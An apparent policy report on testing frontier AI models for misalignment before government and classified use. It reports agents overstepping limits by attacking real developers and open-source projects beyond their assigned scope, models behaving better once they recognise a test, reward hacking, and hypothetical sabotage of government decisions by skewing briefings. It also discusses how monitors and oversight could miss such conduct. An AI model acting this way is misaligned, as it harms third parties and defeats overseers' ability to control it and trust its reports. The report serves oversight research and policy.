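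Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided internet access and removed the classifiers. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed which networks the agents could attack but did not tell them how they could use the internet. AISI accepts that its design contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. However, agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt is at best a partial explanation.

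It is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote at one point that it was probably "actually in 2026" and that the site it was using was genuine. It still appears to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

AISI and Anthropic returned to the incident in October. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions and either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model agreed that the attack was harmful and then went ahead. When it was wrong about its targets,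 it always mistook real people for simulated ones. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" because the errors all favoured carrying on with the task.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point in the transcript and found that Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% applies only after the model's earlier attempts have failed, and most runs never reach that point. Still, the gap is large, and it must come from the models themselves because all four started from the same place. Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but a sealed government network has that protection only if the deployer runs something equivalent.

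### Supply chain attacks in simulation

On 28 September 2026, before its October follow-up on Mythos 5, AISI published the results of a harmless test that drew on earlier incidents. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that AISI gave models a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task, inside an isolated environment with no internet connection. AISI simulated all the software projects and developers outside the model's assigned scope, and again switched off the classifiers.

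AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. Astra carried a supply chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

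Astra also differed from the older models in often asking for permission first; Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It got an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had reasoned that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A deployer might reasonably prefer the model that asks, but only if someone with authority reads the request and the agent cannot proceed without an answer.

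Astra behaved worse than Sol on AISI's test but much better on OpenAI's own. OpenAI built its test after the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rates as 48.2% for Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra.

Critics have accused OpenAI of emphasising favourable results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for omitting the independent findings, although they were described in the accompanying system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* suggests that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing their cause. It notes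 that in a simulated coding deployment, Astra's most serious flagged misbehaviour was about half as common as Sol's, while the milder kinds were almost exactly as common. That fits the essay's explanation, but it would also fit if OpenAI had simply worked hardest on the worst problems.

A week after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It clarified which tests it had built after training and how its scope test related to that training. It also cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. These points affect how to interpret the 0.0% result, because a model's score on a test that resembles its training is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

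The damage a misbehaving agent could do also depends on its skill. In December 2026, AISI published a test of skill alone, in which it told models to take over a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while Sol always failed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models had no internet access. A setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login credentials.

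Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits of the test. The network was small, it lacked some standard protections, and no security team was watching it. AISI notes that few companies now run a network entirely on their own premises. Sealed government networks are closer to that design, so the result applies more directly to them than to most businesses, though real government networks are much larger and have staff who respond to alarms. The test did not measure the models' alignment, because they were following orders, but it does mean that deployers can no longer assume an agent that exceeded its permissions would be too unskilled to get far.

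### Evaluation awareness

A weakness of all these experiments is that the model may recognize that it is probably being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters because models tend to behave better when they think someone is assessing them. CNAS cites a set of misalignment tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 indicated such awareness less than 10% of the time and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so more than 80% of the time. These figures exclude any cases in which a model recognized the test without mentioning it.

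To test whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved better because it had become better at recognizing tests, Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with that recognition. The model then misbehaved more often, so at least some of its good conduct depended on recognizing tests, and an ordinary test would have overstated how safe it was. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, appears to sharply increase awareness of being tested, and developers have relied on it heavily since late 2024.

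Evaluation awareness also complicates tests of newer models. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers it the main limitation of its September results, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the reasons for caution about its alignment tests of Astra, and its system card has a section on cases where the model reasons about how a grader will score it. The percentages for the two Sonnet models come from particular tests and should not be applied to Astra or Mythos 5.

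A more convincing mock-up is hard to build because an agent can investigate its surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

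A real enclave would contain far more signs that it is real than any mock-up. It holds years of correspondence between people who know one another, along with half-finished projects, broken links and contradictory files that no researcher would bother to invent. A model that recognized the setting as real might behave worse than it does in tests, in which case the rates of bad behaviour measured in the laboratory would be too low.

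A model could also mistake a real operation for an exercise. A model trained on public data has seen secret documents mostly in leaks, in fiction and perhaps in tests. On a machine with no internet connection, surrounded by files marked secret, it might well conclude that it is in an exercise, because a sandbox looks much the same. It would also have few ways to check, since it could not reach public websites to confirm the date or a person's existence. Mythos 5 dismissed real people as simulated even with access to the live internet. Anthropic has described other incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation. An agent that mistook a real operation for an exercise might behave impeccably because it expected to be graded, or recklessly because it thought its actions had no real consequences. Experiments in mock-ups cannot show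 how a model would act under this mistaken belief, because a model that believes it is in an exercise there is correct.

### Training and testing with military content

Government versions of models may receive extra training for their work, and experiments suggest that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior more broadly. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model fine-tuned (trained further on a small specialized dataset) to write insecure code without warning the user also became hostile and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

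In 2026 researchers ran a small experiment to look for the same effect with data related to the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing. They fine-tuned separate copies of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on three datasets of 3,000 questions and answers each. Two datasets contained advice that disregarded privacy, one mildly and one strongly. The third encouraged rash action without human input. They then asked each copy open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent, scored low for alignment and had little to do with the subject of the training data.

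| Training data | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25% | 74.1 |
| Mild disregard for privacy | 0.25% | 79.0 |
| Strong disregard for privacy | 11.25% | 55.0 |
| Rash autonomous action | 0.00% | 74.3 |

Only the strong privacy data had an effect, though the researchers had expected more from the other two datasets. They called the work a proof of concept and suggested that larger datasets might change the result. The experiment is weak evidence about military use. The datasets consisted of wrong answers and bad practices, such as advice against two-factor authentication, so the model may have learned to give bad advice in general. Training on lawful surveillance work, done competently for a legitimate supervisor, might not have that effect. The autonomy data contained nothing about weapons.

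In related Anthropic research described by CNAS, models that learned to cheat for rewards during training became more likely to sabotage, deceive and cooperate with malicious requests in other settings. After standard safety training, they seemed aligned on prompts like those used in that training but remained misaligned on other tasks. The wider misbehaviour did not develop when the researchers presented the cheating as acceptable. Training a model for authorized deception might therefore be safer if the training makes the authorization explicit, though nobody has demonstrated this for military tasks.

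Crisis simulations test how readily a model escalates a conflict. The model plays the leader of a state in a confrontation and chooses among steps such as negotiation, sanctions and attack. A model that escalates too readily would be a dangerous adviser, but it is not necessarily misaligned. It may have poor judgement, or it may be playing an aggressive leader because the role seems to call for one. To detect misalignment, a researcher would have to instruct the model to avoid escalation, then check whether it complied and whether it reported its moves honestly.

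The most useful experiment for a defence ministry would give a model the same tools, instructions and incentive to misbehave in a simulated company and a simulated military headquarters, then compare the results. None of the company simulations, cyber tests or fine-tuning experiments makes this comparison, so whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely remains an open question. AISI published work in April 2026 on how a model's environment affects its tendency to act against its users' intentions, and the same methods could be used to compare civilian and military settings.

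### Contrived scenarios and real rates

The most common criticism of this research is that the scenarios are contrived. If a researcher writes a story in which blackmail is the obvious next step, and the model then commits blackmail, the experiment may have measured little more than the model's ability to follow a plot. Lynch and colleagues concede much of this about their own scenario. CNAS replies that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits the assurance a developer can give about less contrived ones. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims that a model would never blackmail its users, but it does not help an agency estimate how often its own model will do so.

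The objection that test scenarios are contrived applies much less to some results than to the experiments set in invented companies. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and found that it sometimes made claims to users that its own reasoning contradicted. For instance, it invented facts and citations or said it had done things it had not. These deceptions are less dramatic than blackmail, but an invented citation could do serious damage in intelligence work. AISI's cheating study used ordinary capability tests, with no story designed to elicit cheating.

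Experiments are most informative when researchers change one condition and hold the rest constant. AISI edited the summary for Mythos 5 to test whether ignorance explained the attacks, and found that better information did not reduce them. Anthropic replayed the same situation with different models. Deployers can use such comparisons to learn which models need the closest supervision and which conditions to avoid, such as giving an agent a task it cannot complete within its permissions.

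A model's failure rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate elsewhere. Sol went out of scope in 48.2% of runs on OpenAI's test and completed an attack in 6.3% on AISI's. Astra's rate was 0.0% on OpenAI's test and 29.2% on AISI's, and *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites an earlier AISI evaluation with a rate of up to 12% when the instructions were ambiguous about using the internet. An agency that chose between the two models based on one test could easily have picked the wrong one for its own network. Estimating the rate there would require counting failures by the installed version, with the agency's own data, instructions and permissions, and whatever filters the government model has kept.

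## What developers have reported about their government models

Some agencies use government models, which are commercial models that the developer has adapted for government work, for example to refuse fewer requests that involve classified material. The model on a classified network may therefore differ from the one that outside researchers test. Developers rarely publish evidence on how the adapted versions behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, dated February 2026, contains the most detailed public account, which is about one page on Claude Gov. The company's talks with the Pentagon broke down that same month.

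### The assessment of Claude Gov

The Claude Gov model in that report was a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5, lightly fine-tuned to refuse less often in classified settings. Anthropic tested it with an automated behavioural audit, in which an investigator model puts the tested model through simulated conversations and tasks, and a model then scores the transcripts for traits such as deception. The investigator was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that rarely refuses, which helps when it has to play a user making dangerous requests.

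The same report assesses a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. Anthropic built this version for its own tests of dangerous capabilities and does not supply it to governments, but the assessment gives some idea of what happens when a developer removes refusals more thoroughly.

| | Claude Gov | Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Significantly more cooperation than the public model | Almost no open refusals, even under instructions to refuse |
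| Deception and sabotage | Little or no change | Modest increase, within the very low range of recent models |
| Character traits | Slightly worse, within the range of earlier models | Mildly to moderately worse, within the range of recent models |
| Remarks about being in a test | Fewer | Fewer |

Anthropic concluded that it had no specific concern about sabotage by Claude Gov. In some cases, however, the model cooperated with harmful requests of kinds that the fine-tuning was never meant to cover. Anthropic sets this aside because its analysis concerns models that cause harm on their own, but a deployer also has to consider misuse by its staff. An agency that wanted a model willing to discuss secret weapons reports might also have received one more willing to help a rogue employee. It is unclear which requests were involved, and Anthropic redacted part of the passage to protect intellectual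 property.

The finding is a mild, real-world case similar to the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced in the laboratory. A model that refused less in one area also refused less in others, but it did not become noticeably more deceptive.

Claude Gov's deception scores were unchanged from those of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when Anthropic inhibited its recognition of tests. Claude Gov mentioned testing less often, but Anthropic does not take this to mean that it noticed tests less often. Claude models tend to mention testing when they refuse, so a model that refuses less has fewer occasions to mention it. If that explanation is right, Claude Gov resembles Sonnet 4.5, whose good scores depended partly on recognizing tests. The unchanged scores are decent evidence that the government fine-tuning did little damage, but much weaker evidence of how either model acts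 when it believes a situation is real.

Anthropic ran only behavioural tests on the two variants. Reasoning that light fine-tuning would change little, it relied on what it had already published about the public models for capabilities, behaviour during training, unspoken awareness of tests and, to a lesser extent, internal states. That is plausible, but elsewhere in the report Anthropic warns that even small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment. It exempts only minor "patches" that use less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning. Its account of Claude Gov does not give that figure for the model, nor does it give rates or the number of conversations. Because of infrastructure limits, Anthropic also used a simpler test set-up for Claude Gov and compared it with a different set of models, so the two columns of the table are not strictly comparable.

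The assessment does not describe any trial with an agency's files, tools or permissions. The audit could therefore detect a general change in the model's character, but not a fault that appears only when the model works as an agent in a secure enclave (the protected part of a network where an agency keeps a model and its data).

In many cases, the Opus variant stated in its reasoning that a request was harmful or inappropriate, then answered anyway. In these cases, training the model to refuse less had not stopped it from judging requests harmful, and a reader of its reasoning could see that judgment. The variant was also much more lenient when Anthropic asked it to grade other models' cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic does not generally use such models as graders. An agency that chose the model least likely to refuse to monitor its AI agents could get a monitor that is too lenient,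 though Anthropic reports no grading test of Claude Gov itself.

Anthropic trained these models, designed the tests and had a commercial interest in the outcome, and Opus 4.6 scored the transcripts of its own variant. Anthropic still published unfavorable results, which makes the page more credible, but outsiders cannot check the tests without the transcripts.

### Sabotage of government decisions

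Anthropic also examines how one of its models could contribute to a catastrophe from inside a major government. It calls the main danger decision sabotage, in which a model that officials use very widely shapes the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers to push the government toward actions that increase the model's access or serve some other interest of the model. Anthropic believes that governments account for a large majority of the risk that doesn't come from the use of its models at AI companies.

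A model that prepares briefings for officials deciding how much authority to give AI agents could leave out one report of an agent's failure and still produce a defensible summary. A single omission would probably change nothing, so to influence the decision, the model would have to select material strategically across many briefings, for both the officials and their advisers, without anyone noticing a pattern. Anthropic therefore rates this kind of sabotage as moderately complex and requiring a high frequency of actions.

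Anthropic bases its main reassurance on that requirement. A model that acts this often, in so many contexts, would need a consistent goal, and Anthropic found no sign of one in Opus 4.6. It considers this a strong mitigating factor that is largely sufficient to rule out the risk. But its grounds for expecting the same behaviour in government work are "a few very lightweight assessments" from the audit of Opus 4.6, while the model it was supplying for classified work was derived from Sonnet 4.5.

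Anthropic makes an exception for backdoors planted by an adversary. It has seen none succeed and thinks such an attack is unlikely to work. However, it sees so little of how governments use its models that it struggles to build realistic tests, and it is not confident that it would catch a backdoor before deployment.

A second factor, which Anthropic rates as moderate, is that governments adopt new technology cautiously and would give Claude less freedom than Anthropic does. This may be true of legislatures, which the company had particularly in mind, but it was already doubtful for the Pentagon, given Hegseth's January strategy. Anthropic rates the last factor, monitoring, as weak. It hopes that officials would notice something odd in the model's written reasoning or in a clumsy recommendation. AISI's later study of cheating gives reason to doubt this, because the written reasoning often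 showed no sign of a forbidden action.

Anthropic does not rate the government scenario separately. It put the overall risk of catastrophe from sabotage at "very low but not negligible". That rating covers only catastrophes, so it does not rule out substantial lesser damage, such as a corrupted database or a misleading assessment of one foreign army.

The report's argument assumes, among other things, that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. The report says Anthropic would reconsider if it learned that any system built on a language model, not just Claude, had such a role in a government where Claude is deployed. Claude was already part of Maven, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight commanders gave its output.

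Another warning sign would be a new model in a setting where one of the dangers clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour. A classified deployment could easily have fewer. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so those staff would have to work for the government or its contractors, and only they could say how many there are.

### METR's review

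METR, an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, a closely related document that includes the government scenario but has no section on Claude Gov. In the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agree with the overall rating, but they only "mostly agree" that sabotage of government decisions adds little to the risk, and they mark the reasoning behind that claim as having a significant issue.

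METR objects to the strong mitigating factor, the claim that Opus 4.6 has no inclination to sabotage. This claim rests on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which METR thought was not sensitive enough to provide strong assurance. Models can probably recognize the artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected their behaviour. METR also knew of low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. In one set of long software tasks, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice the rate of its predecessor, though METR cautions that the comparison is not rigorous. An assessment that misses cheating on programming tasks may not reliably show whether a model would manipulate a government, though the two behaviours are very different.

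METR adds that its confidence in the overall rating rests partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This evidence does not apply well to a government model like Claude Gov, because far fewer people use it, they give it different work, and any serious incident would probably stay secret.

The review was less independent than a regulator's audit would be. METR saw the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic's checks led METR to reword one minor point, which METR says did not affect its main conclusions. The veto seems to have done little harm in this case, since Anthropic allowed METR to publish its criticism. But outsiders cannot know about reviews that developers have blocked, so the published ones give a slightly too favorable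 picture.

### Anthropic's later risk reports

Anthropic's reports have not consistently covered sabotage of government decisions. A pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) listed it, but the *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) left it out, along with every other scenario involving outside organizations. Anthropic said it omitted these scenarios because only a small set of customers could use Mythos Preview, which made the risk from external use low enough to ignore. The update also has no section on Claude Gov.

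That reasoning works for risks that grow with the number of users, but it works badly for governments, where one customer with sensitive permissions may matter more than a million ordinary users. The April update rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" without accounting for such a customer. By May, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

The August report brought back the government scenario. It also raised the estimated risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that Anthropic's step-by-step argument still led to "very low" for the dangers it had listed, and that the company chose "low" because it had become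 less certain of the steps.

The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that Mythos 5 was due to go to selected participants such as the US government, so the August rating applies to at least one model intended for government customers. The rating does not show that Anthropic repeated its tests of Claude Gov. The AISI tests in which Mythos 5 attacked real people took place ten days after the report's cut-off date.

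thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, but doubts parts of the reasoning. Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in particular contexts as less dangerous than misalignment that appears everywhere. The trouble, thezvi points out, is that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. A classified network might well be such a context, with material that the model has never met in a developer's tests. The blogger also questions whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, given that it discovered its models' attacks on real websites only in a retrospective review, after similar trouble at OpenAI. If the developer can miss an attack in its own tests, a government office with fewer specialists could miss one too.

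Anthropic says that since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of these reports. The trust had not requested one for August, thezvi notes. The report that raised the rating therefore had less outside scrutiny than the one METR examined in March.

### OpenAI's promised safeguards

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February and updated on 2 March, describes the company's classified work. It sets out what OpenAI and the Pentagon have agreed to do but contains no test results.

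OpenAI says it will deploy its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. It will run its own safeguards, including classifiers that it can update, and will not supply models without safety training. Its cleared engineers will help the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". If this works as described, OpenAI will see far more of its models' classified use than Anthropic could see of Claude's, and could correct a fault without waiting for government staff to install a new version.

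It is hard to judge how binding these promises are. OpenAI presents them as part of the agreement, but the contract clauses it quotes deal with what the Pentagon may use the models for and do not mention classifiers or researchers. If the Pentagon refused a classifier update or kept a researcher away from certain logs, the quoted clauses would not resolve the dispute. OpenAI says it could end the contract over a violation, but that would be a drastic response to such a disagreement.

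The safeguards also address misuse more than misalignment. OpenAI says that running its own classifiers will let it independently verify that nobody crosses its "red lines", such as the ban on mass domestic surveillance. A classifier that looks for surveillance requests would not detect an agent that receives a legitimate request and covertly skews the answer. The researchers "in the loop" might detect it, but that phrase could mean anything from reading transcripts every day to being on call for failures.

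The quoted clauses require "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, under a Pentagon directive on weapons. An agent that sorts intelligence reports in an office would probably fall outside that requirement. The March update adds that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. Both versions of the statement predate the May agreements on IL6 and IL7, so they cannot show which safeguards apply at those levels now.

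OpenAI also says it is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. This is hard to reconcile with the disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates". A promise not to supply models with their "guardrails off" would still allow a version that refuses less. Anthropic's experience with Claude Gov suggests that the most important thing for OpenAI to test in such a version would be whether it had become more cooperative in areas nobody meant to change.

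Anthropic's results cannot fill that gap, because alignment depends heavily on the details of training. Anthropic does not assume that its findings apply even to its own next model, and there is less reason to think they apply to the other developers' models that the Pentagon has been replacing Claude with.

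## How governments test models before and during classified use

Anthropic tested Claude Gov before delivering it, but only the deploying agency can test a model with the agency's own files and permissions. The Pentagon has long tested the equipment it buys, and it tests AI in the same two stages. These procedures are best at finding faults that a system does not try to hide.

### Developmental and operational testing

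Developmental testing comes first. Engineers run the system in controlled conditions, look for faults and check that they can switch it off. In operational testing, which follows, the system's future users try it in realistic conditions on the kind of work they need it for. With a language model, engineers might first ask it 2,000 questions with known answers about invented files, and then watch analysts ask it hurried, badly worded questions about real files.

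Before developmental or operational testing begins, officials can write a Test and Evaluation Master Plan, which lays out the tests, the measurements and the results the system must achieve. Without required results set in advance, testers could look at the scores and then choose a pass mark that the system had met. The plan also helps officials decide whether a system that did poorly in developmental testing should go on to operational testing.

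Two of the Pentagon's principles for AI, reliability and governability, are directly relevant to misalignment. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) quotes their definitions from the department's 2020 ethical principles and its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing. A reliable system, when used correctly, should consistently do its job well and "dependably not do undesirable things". A governable system is one the agency can "disengage or deactivate" when it shows unintended behaviour.

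These definitions leave much unresolved for a model that may conceal what it does. If an analyst asks for every report on a foreign port and the model returns 11 of the 12, a tester can record that it missed one, but the score does not show whether the omission was deliberate. Pistillo and Stix know of no test that can positively show that a model tends to behave as intended; tests can only detect unintended behavior. "Undesirable" is also ambiguous when the developer and deployer want different things, as they did over surveillance.

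The definition of governable has a different weakness. The Pentagon can cut power to a server at any time, but it needs a reason to do so. Resisting shutdown would clearly violate the principle, but a model that hid its faults well could formally satisfy it and never be shut down.

### The defence act for fiscal 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set defence policy. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write several new policies on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) gives most of the deadlines below, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* gives the 180-day deadline for section 1512.

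| Section | What the Pentagon must produce | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A policy for the security and governance of all AI it uses | Mid-June 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework for the AI it buys | Progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | A standard framework for assessing AI models | Team in place by 1 June 2026; framework by 1 June 2027; major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |
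| 1535 | A steering committee on more advanced future AI | Committee in place by 1 April 2026; report to Congress by 31 January 2027; committee ends 31 December 2027 |

Sections 1512 and 1513 are mainly about attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says the policy under Section 1512 must cover counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and unauthorized access. Section 1513 adds insider threats and tampering, and requires the Pentagon to apply the resulting practices to its AI contractors. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) suggests that both sections could help against someone who deliberately makes a model misaligned. They could help against such an attack if it involved poisoning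 the model, but not against misalignment that arises in ordinary training.

Under section 1513 the department must also weigh the benefits of security requirements against how much they would slow AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to lean towards speed, given Hegseth's January strategy, and urge Congress to check that it weighs the two rigorously.

Section 1533 is more relevant to alignment. It provides for a team, led by the head of the Pentagon's AI office, whose framework must cover performance, testing procedures, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Those principles include reliability and governability, so the team could use them to require tests for concealed misbehaviour, but the section does not oblige it to. Congress set no thresholds and did not define terms such as "governance structures".

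The timetable is slow for this technology. The Pentagon agreed in May 2026 to put frontier models on classified networks, but it does not have to finish assessing its major systems until 20 months later. If it kept to Hegseth's schedule of fielding new models within 30 days of release, it could field and replace several models in that period without assessing any of them under the framework.

The act defines a major system as one that at least 500 people in the department use each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. A chatbot that summarizes travel rules for 10,000 clerks therefore counts as a major system, but an agent that helps 40 officers choose targets does not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the excluded systems may be the most powerful ones, used in the settings that are hardest to monitor. The act does not make clear whether the framework still applies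 to them.

Section 1535 requires a steering committee, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to propose a policy for evaluating and governing AI systems more advanced than today's and to consider how commanders could keep the ability to override them. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and only required it to meet once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due.

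The public knows little about what the Pentagon has delivered. By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, no public document showed whether the steering committee existed. This is only weak evidence of a missed deadline, since the act does not require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the department's plans for the committee. The team under section 1533 must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of certain milestones, so Congress may know considerably more than the public.

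### Public models at the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have separate duties under Section 6602, which directs their heads to evaluate the performance of the AI they buy or build, though WilmerHale notes that it offers little guidance on how. The section also calls for officials to identify systems that several agencies could share without much modification. Sharing saves money, but test results do not transfer as easily as software. A search tool that behaved well on one agency's satellite images would still be untested on another agency's informant files.

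Section 6603 covers the use of publicly available models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, in classified settings. The agencies need policies that set testing standards for common uses, including translation and recognizing objects in images. The standards must cover nine qualities, including performance, safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Apollo Research thinks the trustworthiness requirement could make room for alignment tests. But an agency could also interpret trustworthiness as accuracy, which would be a natural reading for a translation tool. If a model translates 98% of intercepted letters correctly, that score doesn't show whether the errors share a subject, which could be a sign of deliberate mistranslation.

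The section adds that it gives intelligence officers no authority to make a vendor alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

### The unfinished act for fiscal 2027

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 changed the Pentagon's priorities before much of this work was due. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing to bring in the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how officials would reconcile that revision with the slower guidelines under section 1533.

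The defense bills for fiscal 2027 also combine safeguards with a push for rapid deployment. The House bill would create a program to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The version that left committee also contained a framework for deploying AI models rapidly (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the Senate bill lists testing requirements for autonomous weapons and AI, a central store of incident reports, and security standards for AI agents. That bill also calls for the department to deploy agents "at scale and speed".

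A shared incident database might do more for alignment than another round of policy, because one office's odd result means little until someone compares it with odd results from 20 others. The database would depend on staff recognizing incidents.

None of this was law by early December. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but on 14 July the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a joint text in November. The midterm elections made agreement harder, since Democrats are about to take control of both chambers and the parties disagree about total spending and Iran (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)).

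### CAISI and the classified cyber assessment

Most publicly known US government testing of AI models measures capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. This includes the known tests in classified settings. Alignment tests instead measure what a model does when it has a choice.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, has agreements with AI companies to test models before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI reached the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said these were meant to assess "frontier AI capabilities" and improve AI security, in an announcement reprinted in OrangeSlices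 AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments. The phrase describes only where the testing happens. It does not mean that CAISI will check the models the Pentagon uses for secret work, even though the Pentagon had announced its own agreements with some of the same companies four days earlier. Testing in a secure room lets CAISI ask a model classified questions about weapons. The answers provide some evidence of the model's knowledge, but very little evidence of how a version of it behaves months later with an Army command's files.

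Some of the tests may use models with reduced safeguards, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026), a brief secondhand summary. Reducing safeguards makes sense in a capability test, since refusals would hide what a model can do, but the results are then a poor guide to how the model behaves with its safeguards on.

A chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI is one example of what the government has been testing for. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on its 600 questions, whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models often recognized that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway. This is partly a finding about alignment, because developers presumably want their models to weigh such risks.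 But answering a dangerous question openly involves no concealment, and a test of single answers cannot show what an agent does over 50 steps.

A second official program began with an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials measure each model's hacking abilities against secret benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The White House completed the framework by early August, a few weeks after rogue agents broke into companies' systems (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

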